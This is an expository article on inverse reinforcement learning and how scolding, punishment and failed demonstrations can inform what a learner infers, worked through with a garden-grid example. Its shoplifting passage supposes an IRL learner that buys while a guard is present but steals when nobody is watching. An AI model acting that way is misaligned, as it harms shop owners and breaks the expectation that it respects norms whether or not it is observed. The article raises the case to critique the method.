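# Negative feedback from other agents in inverse reinforcement learning

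## How inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns each state or action a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the learner sees the behaviour and has to find the reward function. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey describes IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, without anyone having to specify the reward. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, uses driving to illustrate how hard it is to specify a reward by hand. A programmer would have to list everything a good driver does and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

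The learner usually observes behaviour through demonstrations, which are examples of what the demonstrator wants. People also teach by scolding, punishing and refusing, and a learner that could use these reactions would have another source of evidence about what people want. Whether IRL can use them depends on what the method assumes about its data, and those assumptions are easiest to see in the mathematics.

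The usual definition of inverse reinforcement learning goes back to Stuart Russell in 1998. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Kalman had worked on the idea in 1964 under the name "inverse optimal control". Some researchers want the reward function itself, as a model of an animal or a person; lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention bee foraging and birdsong. Others want a machine that does what the demonstrator did.

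### A garden with a path round it

IRL nearly always describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action) and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of rewards that arrive later. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or how probably, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted:

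V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Suppose a walker starts on the bottom-left tile of a three-by-three grid and is going to a house on the top-right tile. A paved path runs up the left column and along the top row, and the other four tiles are garden. The states are the tiles, and the actions are steps to a neighbouring tile. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that there is no discounting (γ = 1) and that the walker always takes a shortest route, which is two steps up and two to the right in any order. Only one of the six such routes stays on the path all the way.

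An observer sees the walker go up the left column and along the top row to the house. The record of this walk is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the trajectories an IRL learner receives contain no rewards. The observer has to infer whether the walker meant to avoid the garden or just took one of six equally good ways home.

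When the surroundings change, such as when the garden moves to another corner, a learner that knows the reward can plan a new route, but one that has only copied the steps has no basis for choosing one.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the demonstrator to be optimal and characterised every reward function under which that could be true. Their condition compares following the policy with departing from it for one step. Call the action that the policy picks in each state a₁. Write R for the list of rewards of all the states, P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ for the table under some other action a. The values of the states under the policy are then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, which is the discounted sum above in matrix form (I is the identity matrix). The policy is optimal exactly when,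 for every other action a and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In words, the state that action a₁ leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the state that action a leads to. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this from the standard optimality condition for decision processes. The current state's reward is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cancels out of the comparison.

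Many different rewards satisfy the condition. If the reward is zero everywhere, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so any behaviour is optimal. Doubling a reward that fits also gives one that fits. In the grid, if the house has a positive reward and each garden tile has a penalty c, the demonstrated path is optimal when c is 0, because all six routes tie, and it is also optimal when c is 0.01 or 2,000. If we assume the walker is acting optimally, his path rules out only negative values of c, which would mean he enjoys treading on the garden.

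Some less obvious changes to the reward also leave the behaviour unchanged. One way is to assign each tile s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel along a route, leaving Φ(house) − Φ(start), which is the same for all six routes. The online notes *Inverse RL* trace this construction, called potential-based shaping, to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. A reward function with many odd local bonuses can therefore lead to exactly the same choices as a plain one.

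Researchers call a problem like this ill-posed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so more data of the same kind does not help. They also show that if an agent's choices are partly random, an observer can determine the reward by watching the agent pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. For example, if a second environment made the path two steps longer than the way through the garden and the walker still kept to the path, the observer would learn that avoiding the garden is worth at least two extra steps to him.

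Ng and Russell's own remedy was to add two preferences for choosing among the rewards that fit. The first favours rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by as much as possible, within a fixed bound on the size of any reward. The second favours small rewards, ideally zero in most states. These preferences turn IRL into a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently. But if only the garden penalty c is in question, the first preference favours raising c to the bound and the second favours lowering it towards zero, so its size depends on the programmer's settings rather than the walk. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes a more recent alternative, which is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit and put off choosing one.

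### Matching features

For some purposes the true reward is not needed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine that performs as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward. They described each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether a tile is garden, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). The expected reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to run into. If the learner's totals are close to the demonstrator's, μ_E, the rewards must be close too, as the slides from McGill University spell out:

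| w·μ(π) − w·μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

A learner that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts earns the same reward under any weights, so it can do well without knowing the right ones. For example, if the demonstrator keeps to the path and steps on no garden tiles, a learner that also steps on none matches him on that feature, whether or not he cares about the flowers. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights (of length at most 1) under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is negligible.

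Matching leaves its own ambiguity, because many mixtures of policies can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the demonstrator's features, take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. For an environment without chance, that distribution has a simple form:

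P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all available routes, so the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. This model is called noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, choice. The demonstrator no longer has to choose the best route every time, as long as their choices follow these probabilities.

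Fitting the weights means adjusting them until the expected features equal the observed ones. With no penalty, a walker who picks among the six routes at random steps on an average of 11/6, or about 1.83, garden tiles per walk. With a penalty of 2 per tile, the average falls to about 0.19. If an observer counted 19 garden tiles per hundred walks, the fitted penalty would therefore be close to 2. If the observer saw only one walk and it touched no garden tiles, the fitted penalty would grow without limit, because no finite penalty brings the expected count to exactly zero. Preventing this requires some other constraint, such as a term that discourages large weights.

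### Weighing one reward against another

A prior can do the holding back. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the search for one best reward and asked instead how probable each candidate is, given the demonstrations. By Bayes' theorem,

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward function before any behaviour is observed. The other factor is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that reward function were the true one. To calculate it, they too assumed a noisily rational demonstrator, but one who chooses step by step, taking action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α·Q*(s,a)). Q*(s,a) is the total reward to come if the agent takes a now and acts optimally afterwards, and α is the learner's confidence that the demonstrator chooses well. At α = 0 the actions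 carry no information about the reward, and as α grows the demonstrator's choices approach optimal. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. Given a complete and optimal policy, it returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

The garden needs only two candidates. Under one there is no garden penalty, and under the other each garden tile costs 2. Ziebart and colleagues' formula, applied to whole routes, gives these probabilities:

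| Route | Garden tiles | Probability with no penalty | Probability with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up, right, right (the path) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.850 |
| Up, right, up, right | 1 | 0.167 | 0.115 |
| Up, right, right, up | 2 | 0.167 | 0.016 |
| Right, up, up, right | 2 | 0.167 | 0.016 |
| Right, up, right, up | 3 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| Right, right, up, up | 3 | 0.167 | 0.002 |

For the penalty column, Z is 1 + e⁻² + 2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶, or about 1.177, so the path's share is 1/1.177, or about 0.85. With no penalty, its share is 1/6, or about 0.167. If the observer initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, one walk along the path raises the probability of the penalty to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.167), or about 84%. A second walk raises it to 96% and a third to 99%.

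Those later figures are based on treating the walks as independent evidence. Ramachandran and Amir justify the same step in their model by assuming that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed and does not depend on what he did or saw earlier. A walker whom a neighbour scolded between walks would not fit this assumption.

The 84% also depends on the form of the noise. With the step-by-step formula and α = 1, the path has probability 1/4 without a penalty and about 0.86 with one, so the same even prior rises to 78%. The difference is not large in this grid, and it arises because the step-by-step model favours routes that pass few forks. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their opening stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3, while the step-by-step model gives the separate route 1/2 and the others 1/4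 each. A more basic limit is that α and the penalty enter only as a product, so a walker who is twice as reliable and half as bothered by the garden would produce the same figures.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner trying to act well on the demonstrator's behalf should follow the policy that is optimal for the average reward. With a probability of 84%, the average penalty here is 0.84 × 2, or about 1.67 per tile, so the learner keeps to the path.

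A demonstration can therefore show that someone prefers to avoid something even though nothing unpleasant happens in it, because the walker could have taken five other routes and did not. The walk supports only the claim that the walker ranks garden tiles below path tiles, which could mean disliking the garden or liking the path. Replacing the penalty of 2 per garden tile with a bonus of 2 per path tile would leave every probability in the table unchanged, because all six routes have the same length and their totals would shift by the same constant.

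The same inference works outside toy examples. Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They assumed that driving was a cost, but learned the relative costs of turns and types of road from the trips. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, given the start and the destination, the route their model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route and 77% for the step-by-step noisy model, so most of the gain came from learning the costs and little from the choice between the two kinds of noise. One of the learned costs was a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The model inferred this cost from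 positions on a map, without any record of passengers complaining about the route.

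## Why learning from demonstrations alone has no place for a punishment

Suppose the walker steps on one garden tile on his way home, and a neighbour scolds him. A bystander would gather that somebody cares about the garden, but a learner using IRL as described so far would become slightly more confident that the garden does not matter.

When IRL learns from demonstrations alone, neither the data nor the formula that weighs them has a place for the neighbour's reaction. IRL can still represent bad things as negative rewards, such as the penalty of 2 per garden tile or the road penalties that Ziebart and colleagues learned from taxi trips.

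### The missing factor

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines the learner's input as a Markov decision process without its reward function, together with a set of trajectories. A trajectory doesn't record how other agents judged the actions in it. The likelihood also omits these judgements, since in the noisily rational model the probability of a trajectory depends only on its own reward and the rewards of the alternatives.

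Let τ stand for the walk and f for her reaction. The probability of the walk and the reaction together is

P(τ, f | R) = P(τ | R) × P(f | τ, R)

Standard IRL learns only from demonstrations by an agent assumed to act optimally or nearly so. It supplies the first factor, the probability of the walk given a candidate reward function R. The second factor is the probability of the scolding given the walk and R. If nobody specifies how reactions depend on R, this factor is the same for every candidate and cancels out of Bayes' theorem, so adding the scolding to the data does not change what the learner infers about R. To learn from the scolding, the learner needs an assumption about why people scold. Its designer must also decide whose wishes R describes, because in standard IRL R describes the walker's wishes, but the neighbour scolds because of her own.

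Standard IRL can represent a negative reward, but neither its data nor its likelihood includes another agent's reaction, and more demonstrations do not change that. A researcher can add those reactions to the data, with a second likelihood factor to model them, and keep the rest of the method.

All this follows from the definitions, and it differs from several better-known complaints. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, wrote that existing IRL methods "cannot make use of failed demonstrations", which concerns attempts that went wrong, whether or not anybody objected to them. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, hold that blame and praise carry important information about what autonomous systems should do, but they criticise IRL for other reasons. According to the summary in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*,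 they argue that reward functions cannot capture norms that depend on what happened earlier, are hard to interpret and can be hard to transfer to new environments. Scheutz and Little object that agents trained on rewards never derive general principles that they could reason with. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes a more closely related claim, that punishment by third parties and learning norms by watching others are challenging for standard models of reinforcement learning, but it concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given, and not IRL.

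Anyone preparing data for an IRL learner can leave out the scolding, describe it as a feature of the environment, or record it as the neighbour's own behaviour.

### Leaving the scolding out

If the record omits the scolding, the learner receives only the walk: up, right, up, right. This route has a probability of 0.167 with no garden penalty and 0.115 with a penalty of 2 per tile. For an observer who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the probability of a penalty becomes

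0.115 / (0.115 + 0.167) ≈ 0.41

So the walk lowers the learner's probability that the garden matters from 50% to about 41%. If the man takes the same route ten times, it falls to about 2%, even though the neighbour scolds him every time.

This is a reasonable description of the walker, who evidently does not mind treading on the garden. It goes wrong when the learner uses his reward function to guide its own behaviour, which is what many people want IRL for. The learner then treats the punished act as endorsed, because in this model an action is evidence only of what the agent who took it preferred.

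Scolding often works, and when it does, it changes later demonstrations. Suppose the man keeps to the path on his next walk. From the two walks together, the learner infers a 78% probability of a garden penalty, which is roughly what the neighbour would want. But the learner assumes that his policy never changed, so it treats the first walk as a mistake and the second as his settled preference, when he actually changed his behaviour because someone shouted at him. Whether he now dislikes the garden or only the shouting will affect where he walks once the neighbour moves away.

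### Treating the punisher as part of the surroundings

A more careful modeller could treat the neighbour as part of the environment, like the weather. The state then includes whether she is at her window, and the transition probabilities include the chance that stepping on the grass leads to a scolding. The learner can attach a negative reward to the scolding itself.

An example from Arnold and colleagues shows where this leads. An agent with 50 dollars stands in a shop that sells a trinket. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30. The agent can pick it up, put it down, buy it or leave, and each step spent in the shop costs 0.1. If the agent leaves with the trinket and has not paid, the shop catches it with some small probability p, and being caught costs 100. Ignoring the small cost per step, the two options are worth

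buying: 60 − 30 = 30

stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing has the higher average return whenever p is below 0.3. At p = 0.1, it brings 50 on average, against 30 for buying. (This assumes the rules let a thief keep the trinket even when caught. If the shop took it back, the threshold would drop to about 0.19.) Arnold and colleagues argue that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in this shop will soon learn to steal, and that a learner applying IRL to its behaviour will learn to shoplift as well. They present this as a case of bad data, which they say is a problem for any attempt to learn morality by observation, including IRL. The model contains a large punishment, but the learner treats it as one more amount to subtract from the value of the trinket.

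Honest customers do not remove the difficulty. Raise p to 0.5 and stealing brings only 10, so the agents buy. They may do so because they fear the penalty. They may equally well be people who never think about the penalty and dislike stealing itself, at a cost to them of 50:

| What the agents care about | Stealing when p = 0.5 | Stealing when p = 0 | Buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 100 if caught | 10 | 60 | 30 |
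| Stealing itself, which costs them 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In the guarded shop, each option has the same value under both explanations, so they predict the same behaviour, including its noise. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out for any such pair of rewards, no estimator based on that behaviour alone can tell them apart. A learner that settles on fear of the penalty as the explanation will buy the trinket while the guard is there. If its owner sends it to a shop with no guard, it will steal, because stealing is now worth 60 and buying 30.

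Watching the same customers in the unguarded shop would resolve the ambiguity, in line with Cao and colleagues' point about sufficiently different environments. If the customers still buy, they dislike stealing. If they steal, the learner will correctly identify their reward function, and it too will steal whenever nobody is looking. Better data would not prevent this misbehaviour, because the learner infers the customers' reward function, which does not include the shopkeeper's wishes.

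The model would be no different if the loss of 100 came from slipping on a wet floor by the exit. *A Theory of Appropriateness*, which counts both approval and disapproval as sanctions, holds that a sanction rewards or punishes its target and also signals what is normative to everyone else who sees it or hears about it. Modelling the punisher as a hazard keeps the effect on the target but leaves out this signal.

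### Treating the punishment as a demonstration

IRL applies to any agent's behaviour, so a modeller could give the learner the neighbour's trajectory instead of the walker's. In the state "man on the grass", the neighbour took the action "scold" when she could have gone on reading. IRL will look for a reward function under which scolding is better than reading in that state.

A learner that adopts this reward function has learned to scold people who walk on the grass, but nothing about where it should walk itself, because the neighbour was indoors. It also can't tell why she scolds them. She may want people to keep off the grass, or she may enjoy telling them off, in which case a learner with her reward function would have reason to leave the gate open for trespassers. To infer what she wants for the grass, the learner needs a model of what she expects the scolding to achieve.

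Sometimes one would want an artificial agent to punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied groups of learning agents that could see every act of sanctioning in the group. They gave each agent a classifier that sorts observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motivation to punish in accord with the group. They added that motivation deliberately, with the stated purpose of helping the group achieve collective action, whereas a learner that copies a punisher acquires something like it by accident.

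### Forbidden or merely useless

Punishments fit badly into inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but Arnold and colleagues also object to leaving them out and learning only from good behaviour. An IRL learner cannot choose which parts of the state space it observes, and well-behaved demonstrators stay out of the forbidden parts. They argue that we have norms because nobody should have to experience certain actions to find out about them. Their example of something an agent should not learn by trial and error is stabbing a person.

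Demonstrators also stay out of many states because there is nothing useful to them there. A learner therefore can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether an unvisited state is forbidden or just useless, which is the coverage problem.

How serious it is depends on how likely the demonstrator was to go there anyway. Take the hypothesis that one particular tile is off limits, and compare it with the hypothesis that there are no restrictions. Let q be the probability that an unrestricted walker would enter the tile on a given walk. A ban removes the routes through the tile and spreads their probability over the remaining routes, so each walk that avoids the tile multiplies the odds of a ban by

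1 / (1 − q)

In the three-by-three grid, four of the six routes pass through the central tile. If the walker has no preference among the routes, q is 2/3 for that tile, and a single walk along the path triples the odds of a ban there, raising a 50% prior to 75%. Only one route passes through the bottom-right corner, so q is 1/6 there, and the same walk raises a 50% prior to only 55%.

If we add a compost heap on an extra tile behind the starting point, no shortest route crosses that tile, so q is 0. The probability of a ban stays at 50%, even after a thousand walks.

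### Inferring prohibitions from what people avoid

The same formula gives the best answer to the coverage problem, because the absence of an action from the demonstrations is strong evidence when q is high. If a shortcut would have saved somebody ten minutes and he took the longer route every day for a year, something was probably stopping him. Constraint inference algorithms use this reasoning and need no punishments.

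Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward function that the learner already has, such as "take the shortest route". They then look for a set C of hard constraints, meaning states, actions or features that the agent must avoid altogether. The noisily rational formula stays almost as it was:

P(route | C) = exp(reward of route) / Z(C), or 0 if the route breaks a constraint

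Z(C) now sums over only the permitted routes. The demonstrations and the reward are fixed, so the demonstrations are most probable when Z(C) is smallest. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of what an unrestricted agent would have done, without ruling out anything a demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unlimited search would forbid every action that no demonstrator took. Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

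One test of the algorithm used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, with a reward function learned from walks across the same space when it was empty. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, although it missed some blocked cells and marked three free ones as blocked. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, with 100 demonstrations, it recovered constraints on states, actions and features but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and hardly any of them would have made that move even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations gave little evidence of the ban.

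McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach to environments that involve chance. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood, and the family of methods that shares its name can handle constraints of unknown form. However, these methods usually have to explore as they learn, and may break the constraints while exploring.

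Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to avoid that exploration. Their method learns from safe demonstrations how the environment responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, simulates the results, and treats any variant that would have earned more reward than the original as a probable violation. If the demonstrator always takes the best permitted course, any course that would have earned more reward must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

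The argument works only if another route is strictly better than the one taken. All six routes through the three-by-three grid tie, so the walker's choice among them gives no information about the garden. If a diagonal route through the central tile saved two steps and the walker cared only about steps, then his going around the tile would prove that the diagonal route broke a constraint. Zhang and colleagues do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly, and they use the result as a rule of thumb for choosing training examples.

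The method works fairly well in simulation. In four mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five robot tasks, controllers trained with the inferred constraints broke the true ones between 35% and 97% less often than controllers trained with ICSDICE. These controllers still broke the true constraints, on one task in about 15 of every 1,000 time steps, down from 82.

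All these results depend on knowing the reward, because the learner must know what the demonstrator would have done if nothing were forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a known reward function in its problem definition. In the garden example, suppose the learner knows that the walker dislikes mud, which lowers his reward by 2 per garden tile. The chance that he would have entered the central tile if it were allowed then drops from 67% to 15%. One walk along the path now raises the probability of a ban on that tile from 50% to only 54%, instead of 75%, because his dislike of mud already explains most of what a ban would explain.

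Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to learn preferences and prohibitions together. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a six-by-six grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, and forbade both to enter water. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, their algorithm learned both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary tiles that neither kind of traveller had visited, which is the coverage problem. Across 50 sets of demonstrations, it found about 96% of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 87% of the tiles it marked were forbidden. The fitted preferences included an aversion to water in both groups, so the algorithm had explained the same avoidance twice, as a dislike and as a ban. Shah and colleagues also report that an unvisited tile on the best route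 makes a large difference to the likelihood, while one off to the side makes almost none, as the formula with q predicts.

Variety among the demonstrators helps because different errands make different tiles useful. Someone who takes the long way round to deliver a parcel to a door just beyond the compost heap provides evidence about the heap that the man walking home can't. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* uses a version of constraint learning in which several tasks, each with its own reward, share one constraint. The learner plans for each task, looks for states that its own plans visit and the experts avoid, marks those as forbidden, and plans again.

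Demonstrators can teach a prohibition without punishment if the learner knows fairly well what the demonstrators wanted and the forbidden act would otherwise have been worth doing. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) reports experiments in which artificial agents learned one another's norms and kept to them without sanctions. It adds that sanctions become important when one cannot control the other agents' motivations.

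The learner obtains a boundary this way, but it may not be the one people had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes inferred constraints as those that "forbid highly rewarding behavior that the expert nevertheless chose not to take". A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable. A careful driver avoids the wall and any state in which the car is too fast and too close to stop, so the learner sees a single region that the driver never enters.

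Demonstrations also don't reveal the reason for a boundary. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is either infeasible or prohibited. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both limits the same way. This does no harm if the learner drives the same car, but a learner with a stronger engine would still keep its acceleration within 4 m/s², even though nobody had prohibited going above it. The method also cannot distinguish a walker who stays out of the garden out of respect from one who stays out because he knows the neighbour is at her window.

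Constraint inference has more trouble with the scolded walk than ordinary IRL does. A hard constraint gives any route that breaks it probability zero, so a single demonstration that crosses a tile rules out a ban on that tile, whereas the softer model left the garden penalty at 41%. Scobee and Sastry state that their algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future work. Until then, somebody has to remove the offending walks from the data before learning begins, and the obvious way to find them is to check which ones the neighbour scolded.

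## The view that punished behaviour is a demonstration of what not to do

A learner can keep the scolded walks as examples of what not to do, rather than discard them. This is the smallest extension of IRL that makes any use of the scoldings. The learner then has a set D of successful demonstrations and a set F of failed ones, and the rest of the method stays much the same. It uses the scoldings only to assign each walk to D or F, and doesn't include them in the data.

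### Matching one pile and moving away from the other

In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues published IRL from failure, which they believed to be the first algorithm of this sort. It builds on a version of Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method that allows for chance in the environment. The learner can simply match the feature totals of successful demonstrations. Failed demonstrations are harder to use because, as Shiarlis and colleagues point out, they don't show whether the whole course of action was a mistake or only one feature of it.

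They first considered requiring the learner's totals to differ from the failed ones by some margin, but this made the optimisation awkward. Their solution was to give the difference a name, z, and reward it. For each feature k, the learner's expected total μₖ(π) must satisfy

μₖ(π) = μₖ(D)

μₖ(π) − μₖ(F) = zₖ

where μₖ(D) and μₖ(F) are the average totals in the two piles, and the learner's own totals are worked out from the starting positions of the pile in question. Subject to these conditions, the learner maximises

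H(π) + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

H(π) is the entropy of the policy. θₖ sets how strongly and in which direction the learner should differ from the failures on feature k. The last term keeps the θ's small, and the programmer chooses λ.

To solve this, one attaches a multiplier to each condition, wₖᴰ to the matching and wₖᶠ to the difference, and sets the derivatives to zero. The derivatives for z and θ give θₖ = wₖᶠ and zₖ = λwₖᶠ. Putting the second result into the definition of zₖ gives the weight on failures directly:

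wₖᶠ = (μₖ(π) − μₖ(F)) / λ

The derivative for the policy gives noisily rational choice again, with the reward

R(s,a) = Σ (wₖᴰ + wₖᶠ) φₖ(s,a)

The two sets of weights therefore add up to a single reward function. The algorithm plans with the current reward, counts the features that the resulting policy encounters, updates both sets of weights and repeats. It changes wᴰ in small steps to match the successes more closely, but sets wᶠ directly to the value given by the formula. A small change in one can therefore cause a large change in the other, and the learner may oscillate. To prevent this, Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ, which keeps wᶠ close to zero, and reduce it each round until it reaches a minimum.

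The garden example gives a further reason for phasing the failures in. Suppose the number of garden tiles is the only feature and F contains the scolded walk (up, right, up, right), which crosses one garden tile. A learner that has no garden penalty yet picks among the six routes at random and averages 1.83 garden tiles, so it already differs from the failed walk in the wrong direction, by crossing more garden. With λ = 1, the formula gives wᶠ = +0.83, a bonus for treading on the garden. With λ = 20, the bonus is only 0.04, which the successes can easily outweigh. Once the total penalty passes 0.69 per tile, the learner averages less than one garden tile, and the failed walk then pushes it away from the garden.

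The method strictly requires the learner to match the successes but only maximises its difference from the failures, which limits how much the failures can affect the result. For example, ordinary IRL fitted a penalty of about 2 to the hundred walks with 19 garden tiles between them. If the scolded walk is added to F, with λ = 1, the algorithm converges to wᶠ = 0.19 − 1 = −0.81 and wᴰ = −1.19, so the total penalty is still 2. The same happens whenever the successes and failures start from the same places and use the same features. Matching the successes then fixes how far the learner is from the failures, so F can't change the policy that the algorithm converges to. Failures can still speed up learning, and they can change the result if they start elsewhere or if the designer describes them with different features, which the method allows.

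### What the failures added

In the main simulation, a robot crossed a grid towards a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL over 20 runs of 60 iterations, with demonstrations from five starting positions, and scored the learned policies from new ones. The failures came from an agent with a reward function of its own:

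| Scenario | What the successful agent wanted | What the "failed" agent wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | To reach the target and avoid the obstacle | To hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | To reach the target and avoid the obstacle | To hit the obstacle and reach the target |
| Complementary | To reach the target | To hit the obstacle |

The algorithm that used failures scored better than ordinary IRL on the successful agent's reward in all three scenarios. On the failed agent's reward, where lower is better, it improved on ordinary IRL only in the complementary scenario, where the successes gave no information about the obstacle. Its advantage in the contrasting scenario remained when the successes started from as many as 2,000 positions and the failures from only five. The scores were measured after a fixed number of iterations, so some of the gain may reflect faster learning rather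 than a better final result. A factory-planning problem with 512 states gave similar results.

The overlapping scenario is closest to the scolded walk, since the man in the garden also reached his destination. In that scenario, the algorithm correctly gave priority to reaching the target. But even there the failed agent was trying to hit the obstacle, whereas the walker probably doesn't want to harm the flowers and is just trying to get home.

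Shiarlis and colleagues also used a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that a person drives from a distance. An expert recorded 47 trajectories of driving it up to people in a socially acceptable way while avoiding a bystander. For safety, the 59 failures were recorded in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers applied ordinary IRL to each set of trajectories and used the two learned rewards as the ground truth for testing. Over six runs, adding the failures clearly improved the score on the reward learned from the good driving, which means the robot behaved more like the expert. It made no real difference to the score on the reward learned from the bad driving, because imitating the good driving was already enough to avoid the bad behaviour.

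### Which step was at fault

The scolded walk has four steps: up to a path tile, right onto the central garden tile, up to another path tile, and right to the house. Treating the whole walk as an example of what not to do marks all four steps as bad, although only the second entered the garden.

A good walk can help to locate the fault. If each tile is its own feature, the scolded walk and the walk along the path share three tiles, including the house. The only difference is that the scolded walk crosses the centre and the other crosses the top-left corner. Shiarlis and colleagues designed their method so that features on which the good and bad demonstrations agree have little influence, and here it would put nearly all the blame in the right place. But this needs a good walk that is almost identical to the bad one. It also can't rule out that the walker was scolded for missing the corner,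 where he might have been supposed to pick up the post.

People can also mark the fault themselves. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, had the learner propose a trajectory and ask a person to cut it into good and bad segments. They adapted Bayesian IRL so that each labelled step counts as evidence. Good means that the action was optimal in that state and bad means that it was not, with probabilities

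P(good | s, a, R) = exp(α·Q*(s,a)) / Z

P(bad | s, a, R) = 1 − P(good | s, a, R)

Z is the sum of exp(α·Q*) over the actions available in s. This supplies the likelihood factor for reactions that standard IRL lacks.

Using the same two hypotheses as before (no garden penalty, or a penalty of 2 per tile, equally likely at the start) and α = 1, consider the step into the garden. A noisily rational walker who minds the garden takes it with probability 0.12, and one who doesn't takes it with probability 0.5. The label "bad" therefore has a probability of 0.88 under the penalty and 0.5 without it, and the penalty's probability rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5), or 64%. The other labels work in the same way, apart from the last step, where the walker has no choice:

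| Labels on the scolded walk | Probability of a garden penalty |
|---|---|
| Step into the garden bad, the others good | 86% |
| Step into the garden bad, the others unlabelled | 64% |
| Step out of the garden bad, the others unlabelled | 19% |
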